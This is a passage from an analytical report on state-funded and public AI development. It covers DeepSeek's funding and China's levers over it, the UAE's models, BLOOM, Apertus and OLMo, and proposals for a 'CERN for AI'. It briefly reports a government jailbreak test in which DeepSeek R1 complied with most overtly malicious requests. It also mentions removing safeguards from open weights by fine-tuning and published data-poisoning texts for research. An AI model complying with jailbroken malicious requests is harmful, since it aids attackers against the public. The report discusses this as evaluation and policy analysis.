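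DeepSeek raised more than twice as much in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* revealed who had invested, and 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarised the figures in Chinese:

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL and associates | 5 billion | 10 billion |
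| National AI fund | About 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share from all state investors | 2% | 27% |

The new state investors included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks. Each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. If DeepSeek raised the second round at the valuation it had planned in August, about 500 billion yuan, all the state investors together own only about 5% of the company.

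The two telephone companies probably also have few votes. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, registration records list them as members of a new partnership set up for the round. If Liang manages that partnership on the same terms as the first, he still controls nearly every vote.

A very small stake can still matter if it carries special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint a director. The reported terms at DeepSeek include no such rights, but the national AI fund's exemption from Liang's partnership is a reason not to rule them out.

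Some of the rise from 2% to 27% reflects pent-up demand rather than a state push for more control over DeepSeek. 金融界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the first round who recalled that many state institutions and insurers had been unable to invest. DeepSeek then doubled its target for the second round because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended. State companies had cash and were eager to invest.

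### The state's levers

The Chinese state's oldest tool for influencing AI companies is the government guidance fund, a state investment fund that buys stakes in companies to steer capital towards policy goals. A city typically contributes part of the money, raises the rest from banks, state companies and private investors, and hires managers to choose firms in industries it favours. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman estimate that government venture funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

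The national AI fund, which began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), works in a similar way but from Beijing. Its two investments in DeepSeek used about 3% of that money. It can spread the rest over chips, software and applications, but it is too small to pay for a frontier laboratory. The whole fund would not cover one quarter of Anthropic's recent compute bill.

State investors have become much more common in Chinese AI. The data company PitchBook counted fewer than 10 AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to Fortune. The count exaggerates the state's role because it treats a deal with 2% state money, such as DeepSeek's first round, the same as one the state funded entirely. Private money has also become scarcer. Investors put $23.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2021 but $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024,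 less than DeepSeek raised in October alone.

The state can also restrict who else invests. Fortune reports that in late April 2026 China's top economic planning body quietly told ByteDance and two AI start-ups, Moonshot and StepFun, to get government clearance before accepting American capital. Moonshot was then raising $1 billion. Requiring clearance costs the state nothing and makes founders more dependent on Chinese investors, many of which the state owns.

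In 2025, Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. China's commerce ministry responded in January 2026 by reviewing whether the sale complied with its rules on exporting technology. Any Chinese founder hoping to sell to a foreign buyer now risks a similar review, even after moving the headquarters abroad. Such controls make a start-up worth less to foreign investors, who make much of their money when a larger company buys it.

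The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Around the same time, other press reports said that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. These travel limits may make it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese researchers. They also cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues abroad, in a field where people learn much from one another informally.

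The government also pushes companies towards Huawei's Ascend chips. Switching is difficult because AI programs rely on thousands of low-level routines that Nvidia has refined for years, and engineers must rewrite or replace many of them. Training is the hardest part because thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks, and one faulty chip can interrupt them all. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Ascend chips. The attempts failed even with Huawei engineers on site, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while still trying to run the model on Huawei's. DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 models to run on Ascend, according to reports cited in *The Wire China*.

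Companies also need official permission to offer chatbots to the public and to list their shares. Since 2023 they have had to register chatbots with the internet regulator before release, and the answers must uphold "core socialist values". The Shanghai stock exchange announced in June 2026 that it would support listings by good AI model companies with little revenue, a description that fits DeepSeek. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that DeepSeek may list early in 2027. Although Liang can outvote every other shareholder, he still needs officials' consent for most of what he plans.

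### Zhang's platform and the chip funds' record

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in The Wire China in 2026 that these levers form a system. Zhang and S. Alex Yang of London Business School call it "platform state capitalism". A large digital platform attracts businesses with subsidies, makes rules for how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave. In Zhang's view, China manages its technology companies in the same way, using state funds to attract them, regulation to govern them, and exit controls to keep them there.

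Zhang thinks the state is investing in DeepSeek mainly to align it with the rest of the Chinese supply chain, whereas the usual view is that the state is backing a national champion. DeepSeek's models are free and popular, so if they run well on Huawei's chips, more people have a reason to buy those chips. More software developers then write tools for the chips, which makes them more attractive to other buyers. Zhang compares the national AI fund with Alibaba, which has invested in most of China's leading AI start-ups, partly in credits they must spend on its cloud service.

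Critics, including some Americans who oppose public stakes in American AI companies, point to corruption and waste in China's earlier chip funds. Chinese investigators found much of the evidence. In 2022 they opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and several managers connected with it. Zhao Weiguo, who had run the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup until it entered bankruptcy restructuring, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. In Wuhan, a chip factory with a planned investment of more than 100 billion yuan collapsed before it made anything useful.

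Zhang replies that critics overlook a recent change in strategy, and that the state's investments are no longer just another inefficient use of money. But a change in strategy does not by itself make the investments efficient. A government with a coherent plan for an industry can still overpay for weak companies, and managers who decide where billions go can take bribes under the new strategy as well as the old.

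There is some better evidence on the quality of the investments. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds chose firms that looked weaker beforehand than those private funds chose, but that these firms then grew faster. Officials may have seen promise that private investors had missed, for instance in poorer provinces, or state money and government contracts may have produced the growth. The chip funds also did not waste all their money, since they helped finance SMIC, which now makes Huawei's most advanced chips.

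Zhang is persuasive about the state's levers as a whole, but much less so in counting the national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek among the important ones. V4 already worked on Huawei's chips while the fund was still negotiating, so the investment cannot have caused the first adaptation. A 0.28% holding also gives the fund little power to demand more. Chip shortages and official encouragement were probably enough to make DeepSeek adapt its models to Huawei's chips.

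The comparison with a platform is also limited because businesses can move to a rival if a digital platform treats them badly, while China's exit controls are designed to prevent such departures. Officials therefore get less warning when their rules are doing harm.

### Who built China's best models

China's best models come from companies rather than institutions the state founded. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all made models that were among the world's best with open weights, and none began as a government laboratory. This suggests that state direction is not the main source of China's success.

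The obvious comparison with DeepSeek is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute that opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. It began working on large models early, and in June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That number was less impressive than it sounded because Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model, which used only some of its parameters at a time. Wu Dao never became a widely used product, and ChatGPT surprised most of the Chinese industry when it appeared 17 months after the announcement.

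The academy did better at training people. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project, helped found the start-up Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on Wu Dao, later founded Moonshot. The academy's record is a little like that of ICOT in Tokyo, whose researchers were more valuable to Japan than its machines. Today the academy is better known for tools such as its BGE models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that search systems can compare meanings.

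Alibaba had a large cloud business, paying customers and profits from its online shops, all of which the academy lacked. It has released its Qwen models with open weights since 2023. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The academy has never had a budget close to that size, so its weaker models are not evidence that public researchers are less able.

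The government also has considerable power over Alibaba, although it is a private company. Regulators halted the share sale of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, in November 2020 after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April.

Zhipu falls in between. It grew out of Tsinghua University, a public institution, and several city governments have invested in it. Its stock market value was $95 billion in June 2026, compared with valuations of about $59 billion for DeepSeek that month and $30 billion for Moonshot, according to Jiang. Zhipu's public origins and state shareholders evidently did not deter investors.

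The record suggests that the Chinese state has been useful in funding universities and early research, but companies have been much better at turning that work into leading models. DeepSeek did so with no state investment, although many of its researchers had studied at Chinese public universities.

### The gap to American models

Stanford HAI's index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The figure has become a popular way of saying that China has nearly caught up. It comes from the anonymous votes on Arena, and it reflects a difference of about 40 points between scores of around 1,500. On Arena's formula, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time:

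1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56

The percentage means very little because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the American lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. Arena also measures which answers people like, and the model they like best may not be the one that can finish a difficult piece of work.

The figure is also out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released much stronger models since March. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, which is close to the longer pattern. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Counting the American companies' unreleased models would widen the gap.

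Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. A follower that stays seven months behind the leaders therefore needs only about half the compute they used for the same result (3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9), if it can learn their methods.

Some of that learning may come from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Distillation, as this is called, lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, too few to explain most of its success. DeepSeek's published engineering was original and useful, and American companies have studied it.

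### Chip controls and state control

The Chinese state and American export controls each explain only part of the gap, and they affect each other. Beijing promotes Huawei's chips largely because Washington restricts Nvidia's, so a Chinese policy can be partly an effect of the American controls.

Some episodes separate the effects of Chinese policy from those of American export controls fairly well. In 2025 the American government allowed Nvidia to sell China weaker chips, including the H20, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia was willing to sell and American law allowed the sales, so the loss of computing capacity resulted from Chinese policy. DeepSeek's failed training runs on Ascend chips are a similar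 case, if the report that officials encouraged the company to use them is right.

The American controls, on the other hand, cause the shortage of the most powerful chips. They raise the price of the Nvidia chips that still reach China, and they limit Huawei too, because they cover the machines and memory needed to make advanced chips. DeepSeek's second funding round suggests how much the shortage matters. Liang doubled the target partly because of chip prices, and *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes computing power as the round's main priority. DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia.

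It is almost impossible to separate the effects of Chinese and American restrictions on foreign investment, because removing either one alone would change little. The United States has barred its own investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025, more than a year before Beijing introduced its clearance rule.

Export controls cannot fully explain China's lag, because China trailed before they existed. When the academy built Wu Dao in 2021, Chinese laboratories could still buy Nvidia's best chips. State control cannot fully explain the lag either. Mistral, the leading French developer, can buy any chip it can afford and is not under Chinese state control, yet its models have generally been weaker than DeepSeek's.

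Money explains a good part of the rest. Alibaba has promised to spend over three years roughly what Alphabet spent on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026. DeepSeek's two funding rounds, about $23 billion in total, would pay for about seven months of compute at Anthropic's recent rate of spending. The state is partly responsible for this too, because its campaign against large technology companies in 2020 and 2021 probably deterred private investors, though venture capital later fell in many other countries as well.

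A shortage of chips and money probably limits DeepSeek more than state control does. In its first three years it had little state money and considerable freedom, and Liang still named chips as the main obstacle. State control could become the larger constraint if officials insist on Huawei hardware before it is good enough for training.

### What the Chinese state uses its power for

The Chinese government is better placed than most governments to make its AI companies slow down. It could withhold clearance for investors, chips, public release or a stock-market listing, and a company would struggle to overturn such a decision in court. So far it has used its known powers mainly to keep technology and people in China and to control political content. There is little public evidence that officials have held back a frontier model because it was too capable.

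DeepSeek's own record on restraint is weak. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers work for a rival government and compared only a few models, but the difference is too large to dismiss. R1's weights are public, so DeepSeek cannot fix the copies that people already have.

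Those weights are also DeepSeek's greatest contribution to sharing the benefits of AI, because anyone can run the models without paying the company or sending data to China. Users can also remove some of the political control over the models' answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

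Liang answers mostly to officials, who answer to the Communist Party, while Chinese voters and independent courts have almost no say. A Shanghai listing would at least require DeepSeek to publish its accounts. Outsiders know the details of its ownership only because it bought shares in a robot company.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than China in having state bodies build models as well as fund them. Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which trained the Falcon models. Falcon 40B led a popular ranking of open models in mid-2023, and the institute trained its larger successor, Falcon 180B, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek soon overtook the institute. A state university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, builds models with G42, the company behind the Abu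 Dhabi campus. In 2025 they released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, and its shareholders include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and Microsoft. Mubadala and G42 also founded MGX, an investment company that has bought stakes in the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Emirates' own state laboratories have made respectable open models but have not reached the frontier. The country has plenty of money and few of the political obstacles that a public project would face in a democracy, but it still depends on American chips, which require export licences from Washington.

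## Publicly funded AI models, from BLOOM to Apertus

Abu Dhabi's institute could rent thousands of chips with its government's money. Most researchers outside industry have to apply for time on a shared supercomputer or find a donor. Some have still trained large language models and published almost everything about how they did it. BLOOM came from an international collaboration in 2022, Apertus from Swiss universities in 2025, and the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Only Apertus is close to publicly funded science in the strict sense. A company started the BLOOM project, and the fortune of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen has paid for much of Ai2's work.

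### BLOOM

In early 2021 Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began talking to the managers of Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer near Paris. That February their group applied for 5 million hours of chip time, according to BigScience, as the collaboration came to be called. At the time, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept its weights private, so academics could use the best-known language model but not examine its internals.

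Le Scao, Fan and colleagues report in *BLOOM* (2022) that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for the project, including linguists, lawyers and philosophers, and that hundreds contributed directly. They assembled 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and trained a model with 176 billion parameters for 117 days on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. French research agencies gave computing time worth about €3 million, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Slator's *BLOOM AI Language Model* quotes the developers' estimate of $2 million to $5 million at cloud prices. Both figures cover only computing, not the labour of the participants, most of whom had other employers.

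BLOOM was slightly larger than GPT-3 but weaker in English, even though GPT-3 was two years older. When Bloomberg's researchers compared several models in 2023, BLOOM scored about 39% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would earn 25%. GPT-3 had scored 44%, and Google's PaLM, announced three months before BLOOM, had scored 69%. Only about a third of BLOOM's training text was English, which probably explains much of its gap with GPT-3.

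BLOOM also had too little text for its size. In March 2022, just as the run was starting, DeepMind researchers showed that a model makes the best use of its training compute with around 20 tokens of text per parameter. BLOOM would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens to meet that ratio, and it had about a tenth as many. Le Scao and colleagues extended the run by 25 billion tokens of repeated text, but they could not start again with a smaller model because they had only one grant and one run. DeepMind had made the same mistake with its Gopher model, but it was able to train a better-proportioned one.

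BLOOM is now mostly of historical interest. The smaller version of Apertus has 22 times fewer parameters than BLOOM and scores about 62% on the same exam.

### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both versions on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English.

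The larger model took around 6 million chip-hours on Alps, the centre's supercomputer. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $12 million. Swisscom (2025), a telephone company that helped pay for the work, puts the centre's total contribution at more than 10 million chip-hours. The electricity for training alone cost over a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*, which adds that Switzerland was lucky to have bought its chips before American export restrictions.

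The Swiss team followed stricter rules about data than most companies. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. The team checked which sites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed their pages even from copies of the web made years earlier, before the owners had objected. It also used a "Goldfish" training method, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the error calculation. The model is not trained to predict those tokens, so it cannot easily reproduce the passage. In the team's tests, this worked even for texts that appeared 128 times in training.

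These rules probably reduced Apertus's performance somewhat. The chat version of the larger Apertus scored 70% on MMLU, against 88% for a Llama model of the same size that Meta had released nine months earlier. On competition mathematics it scored 31% to Llama's 60%. The gap was smaller on tests of cultural knowledge, where Apertus averaged about 62% and Llama 70%. Before fine-tuning, Apertus scored highest of all the models compared on XCOPA, a test of common sense in many languages. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026, Swissinfo) quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, who put the first version about two years behind the best American models.

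Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. The team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and added the ability to handle images, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel news site uses it to search old parliamentary debates for inconsistencies in politicians' statements.

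Those are good uses for such a model, but there are still few of them. Apertus has passed four million downloads, yet its community lead told Ibrahim of only about 70 known deployments outside the project. The Zurich agency Liip tested version 1.5 in a service that answers residents' questions. The model gave more useful answers than the first version but still strayed from its sources more than commercial models did, and Liip has not used it for clients.

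### OLMo

Ai2 has been closing the gap with companies faster. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), which accompanied the release of OLMo 2, compared the model with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models. OLMo 3 came out in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips and cost an estimated $2.75 million. That cost includes nine days of fine-tuning but not the experiments on smaller models that produced the training recipe. Three more weeks of training on 224 chips, which cost about $230,000, turned the model into OLMo 3.1 Think.

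In tests that Ettinger and colleagues ran themselves, OLMo 3.1 Think scored 96% on competition mathematics and 83% on a set of programming problems. Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size scored 95% and 90%, and Apertus scored 36% and 10%.

Apertus had used about six times as many operations as OLMo 3, so a lack of compute does not explain that gap. Most of it probably comes from what the teams did after pretraining. Ai2 used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which the Swiss team had not yet tried. Ai2 also trained OLMo on long worked solutions, many of them written by other developers' models, including Alibaba's. A public laboratory can follow the frontier fairly cheaply this way, but only if companies keep releasing models it can learn from.

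Stanford HAI's index compares OLMo with Grok 4, which has nearly ninety times as many parameters, and credits careful data preparation alone for OLMo's comparable results on several benchmarks. That explanation leaves out the reinforcement learning and the borrowed solutions. "Comparable" is also generous, since OLMo got three times as many answers wrong as Grok 4 on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest where the index gives OLMo 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%.

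The results also do not show that small models can replace large ones in general. Reinforcement learning helps most with tasks like contest mathematics, because a program can check the answers. On a test of obscure facts, OLMo 3.1 scored 31%, lower than OLMo 2. Small models can store fewer facts. Neither test resembles the day-long software projects that the best commercial models now often finish. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to cost, since many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

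Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in 2026, and Microsoft hired several leading Ai2 researchers, including Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, for a team working on superintelligence. The Decoder connects the departures to a change in Ai2's funding. The institute's main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation, created under Paul Allen's instructions, that prefers applied AI to expensive frontier models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on fine-tuning OLMo, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he didn't get another project of that size started after OLMo 3.

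Public money makes Ai2 somewhat more stable. GeekWire reports that a five-year programme to build open models for science will continue. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia each provide about half of its $152 million funding. Ai2 has also continued its work, and in October 2026 it released new software for training larger mixture-of-experts models. Still, a single donor's change of priorities put the future of the best fully open language model in doubt.

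### A frontier training run on Alps

All of these models are small by commercial standards:

| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text (tokens) | 366 billion | 15 trillion | 5.7 trillion |
| Operations | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 1.1 million | 6 million | 1.4 million |
| Approximate cost | $2–5 million | $12 million | $2.75 million |
| Share of a 10^26-operation run | 0.4% | 7% | 1% |

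The operations for BLOOM and OLMo come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The costs cover computing time only.

Alps is one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, so it is a fair test of what a national scientific machine could do. It has 10,752 chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. If every chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the whole machine would manage 4.3 × 10^18, and the 10^26-operation run would take

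10^26 ÷ (4.3 × 10^18) ≈ 23 million seconds, or about nine months.

That is optimistic. While training Apertus, each chip processed 723 tokens a second, or about 3.2 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed the run would take eleven months, and probably longer, because chips spend more time waiting for one another as their number grows. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that 4,096 chips delivered only about 80% of what perfect scaling from a small group would give.

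No scientific centre could easily set aside its whole machine for that long. Alps runs Switzerland's weather forecasts, which cannot stop for a year, and researchers in climate, physics and materials science also depend on it. France's national centres had 5,156 users in 2024 and processed 2,117 requests for a total of 140 million hours on graphics chips, according to GENCI, the agency that provides the machines. A 10^26-operation run takes about 69 million H100-hours, or roughly half of that total. A committee that granted it would have to turn down hundreds of projects for one language model, which might be out of date by the time it was finished. Even the much smaller Apertus run has caused some debate in Switzerland about its share of public computing.

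Scientific machines are also set up for shorter jobs than model training needs, so the Swiss engineers had to extend the time limit on jobs to 48 hours and write software that queued the next job before each one ended. They also fixed a faulty chip driver and an operating system bug that crashed whole nodes. Other public centres can now use their published solutions.

Companies spend far more on experiments than on the final training run, so the final run would not be the hardest part. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using more than a hundred times as much computing capacity as Alps has. A public host that wanted to work at the frontier would need its own machines and staff who were allowed to run many failed experiments on them.

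### What full release lets outsiders check

Public and non-profit developers do much better on accountability. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released the weights of many models but not the text used to train them. The teams behind Apertus and OLMo are among the few that publish the weights, the data, the code and versions saved during training. Stanford HAI found that only 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code.

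Access to the training data matters because a test score means little if the model has already seen the questions. In 2025 researchers found that some of Alibaba's Qwen models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. One explanation was that the training data had included test questions, and almost any further training helped the models recall the answers. Outsiders could not check this because Alibaba had not published the data. Ettinger and colleagues released a version of OLMo for this kind of research, with its training text and practice problems they had checked for overlap with that text.

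Full release also helps with questions of law and safety. A newspaper that suspects that its articles were used to train Apertus can search the training data, without the court order it would usually need when suing a commercial developer. The Swiss team has published artificial texts for studying data poisoning, in which an attacker hides material in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Because researchers know what these texts contain, they can look for their effects.

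But few people have the time and skill to make these checks, and fewer still have the money to repeat a training run. Openness lets the public look for problems, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the developers fix them. For example, Ticino's officials can inspect Apertus thoroughly, but if they disliked its next version, their main option would be to keep using the old one.

### Schneier's case for public AI

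The security expert Bruce Schneier wants governments to go much further. His essay *Build AI by the People, for the People*, on Schneier on Security, calls for the American government to both fund and direct an AI programme, with technical staff in federal agencies. He argues that large technology companies have repeatedly misled the public and that AI will give them far more influence over people's lives. He writes that an AI assistant will know everything about its owner, like a butler, but secretly work for someone else. Voters could at least influence a public developer through politicians. Small businesses and non-profits could also build on its models without depending on a rival's terms.

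Schneier rejects two cheaper options. He argues that buying models from companies would not give the public control over how they are trained, and that relying on non-profits is risky because their private backers can change direction, as happened at OpenAI. Ai2's OLMo had been the strongest counterexample to the second point, but Ai2's troubles in 2026 are good evidence for it.

Schneier also thinks a government can afford a public model, since it can rent data centres and buy chips without owning the whole supply chain. When ChatGPT was new, he estimated that one training run for a competitive model would cost more than $100 million in computing. A large run still costs roughly that much, but this part of his argument is weaker now because a leading developer spends billions of dollars a year on computing. The American government could afford that, but it would be a much bigger political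 decision than the one Schneier described.

Critics reply that a public developer would produce worse models more slowly, because it would have no competitors and more political interference. Schneier accepts that this could happen but thinks wider access would be worth it, and he cites open-source software as proof that companies are not always the most innovative. Whether he is right depends on the use, since a two-year lag hardly matters to an office translating forms but matters a great deal to a programmer or a hospital. If most people chose the better private models, the public one would do little to reduce companies' influence, though it could still keep prices down and give governments an alternative if a supplier behaved badly.

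### Plans for a "CERN for AI"

European governments on their own are unlikely to match the American companies, and several groups want them to pool their money. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, and a network of European researchers now called CAIRNE has campaigned for one since 2018. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, petitioned for an open international laboratory with 100,000 advanced chips.

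The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It estimated in 2024 that the laboratory would need about €30–35 billion over its first three years, mostly for computing. Alphabet's capital spending was higher than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. European countries would form the core of the laboratory, and close partners such as Britain and Switzerland could join. Programme directors would have wide freedom to start and stop projects, much as they do at DARPA, which would help avoid the kind of fixed plan that hurt Japan's Fifth Generation project.

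In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", which she likened to a CERN for AI. Each would have around 100,000 advanced chips, enough to finish the 10^26-operation run in about a month. Companies would pay for most of each site, and start-ups, researchers and industry would share the machines. Member states approved the legal basis in January 2026. The gigafactories would give Europe more computing capacity, but the plan does not set up a team to build a frontier model.

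The EU's other programmes also mostly provide shared computing. It has chosen 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies time on public supercomputers, and it paid half the €500 million cost of JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 chips. JUPITER could do the 10^26-operation run in about four months if nobody else used it. RAISE, a network for using AI in science, is the programme closest to CERN in spirit. It began in November 2025 with €107 million, a little less than the cost of the example run. OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities and companies building open models for Europe's languages, has a budget of €37 million.

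These sums are small for a frontier laboratory but reasonable for the programmes' aims. Judging by Apertus and OLMo, tens of millions of euros can pay for a useful open model, but it would be a mistake to expect that model to compete with Claude or Gemini.

### How CERN's work differs

CERN succeeded partly because nobody could sell its discoveries or use them in war. Its founding convention states that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. Member governments could easily accept these terms. When CERN's physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, no country lost anything by working with other countries' scientists.

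A frontier AI model is valuable to companies and armies, so countries that owned one jointly would disagree about who should have it. France might not want a free public model to compete with Mistral, while a country without AI companies would want such a model. Defence ministries would ask for access, and some members would refuse to fund the project if those ministries got it. Each member country has one vote on CERN's council, which works well for choosing experiments. It would be a slow way to decide whether to release a model that some members considered dangerous and others had already promised to their industries.

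Time matters less in physics as well. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it was still the best machine of its kind when they switched it on in 2008. An AI laboratory that took fourteen years to build its first system would be too late to be useful. Physicists also have few other places to do such experiments, whereas AI researchers can leave for a company that pays several times as much. CERN's annual budget of about 1.4 billion Swiss francs would cover roughly two weeks of Anthropic's recent compute spending.

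CERN did once produce something of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there. In 1993 the laboratory gave up its rights to the software so that anyone could use it. This is a good example of benefit sharing, but hardly anyone knew then how much the web would be worth, whereas governments that had just spent €35 billion on AI would know the value of what they were sharing.

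The comparison fits better if the laboratory does not try to build a product. It could study how models work, develop tests for dangerous abilities, or build scientific tools that no company finds profitable. Countries have less reason to fight over such results, and researchers might accept lower pay for work they could publish. But it would need access to other developers' frontier models, which companies could refuse unless the law required them to cooperate. Some writers want an international body to build AGI, which would put disagreements over military and commercial value at the centre of its work.

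### Openness against security

Publishing everything would also be harder to justify if the models were more powerful. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. A foreign government that also had the data and code could learn how to build the next model without stealing anything.

The danger is small for today's public models. Before releasing Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues manually tested whether it would help with weapons and other dangerous requests, and found nothing serious enough to delay the release. Even if they had missed something, criminals could get better advice from stronger open models made by companies. Public developers can be this open with little risk largely because their models are less capable than those companies' models.

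Supporters of openness say secrecy has risks of its own. Outside researchers can find hidden flaws before attackers do, and a government with secret control of a powerful model could abuse it. Schneier concedes that the American government is not a perfect example of transparency or a secure store of people's data. These are good reasons to allow outside inspection, but weaker reasons to give everyone the weights of a dangerous model, since inspectors can study a model that the public can't download.

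A public laboratory at the frontier could compromise by publishing its data and code but keeping the weights secret. Criminals could then do little without more than $100 million of computing, though a hostile state could afford to repeat the training run. The Centre for Future Generations proposes restricting access more tightly as the research becomes more sensitive. Either approach would require guards and background checks, and many governments would share secrets that any of them could leak. The laboratory would also lose much of the openness that makes Apertus and OLMo easy to trust, and voters would have to rely on official inspectors to tell them what it was doing.

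## The human genome and protein structure: companies and public science on the same problem

Unequal budgets make it hard to compare public AI laboratories with companies, but there were two closer contests in biology. Between 1998 and 2001, the company Celera Genomics raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. Two decades later DeepMind, by then part of Google, beat university groups at predicting the shapes of proteins. In each contest both sides worked on the same task, and outsiders could check the answers.

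### Two ways to read a genome

The human genome is about 3 billion bases long, bases being the chemical units that biologists write as A, C, G and T. The machines of the 1990s could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so both sides used shotgun sequencing. They broke many copies of the DNA at random, read the fragments, and had a computer join the ones that overlapped. Joining them correctly is hard because the genome is full of near-identical passages, and a fragment from one can seem to fit in many places.

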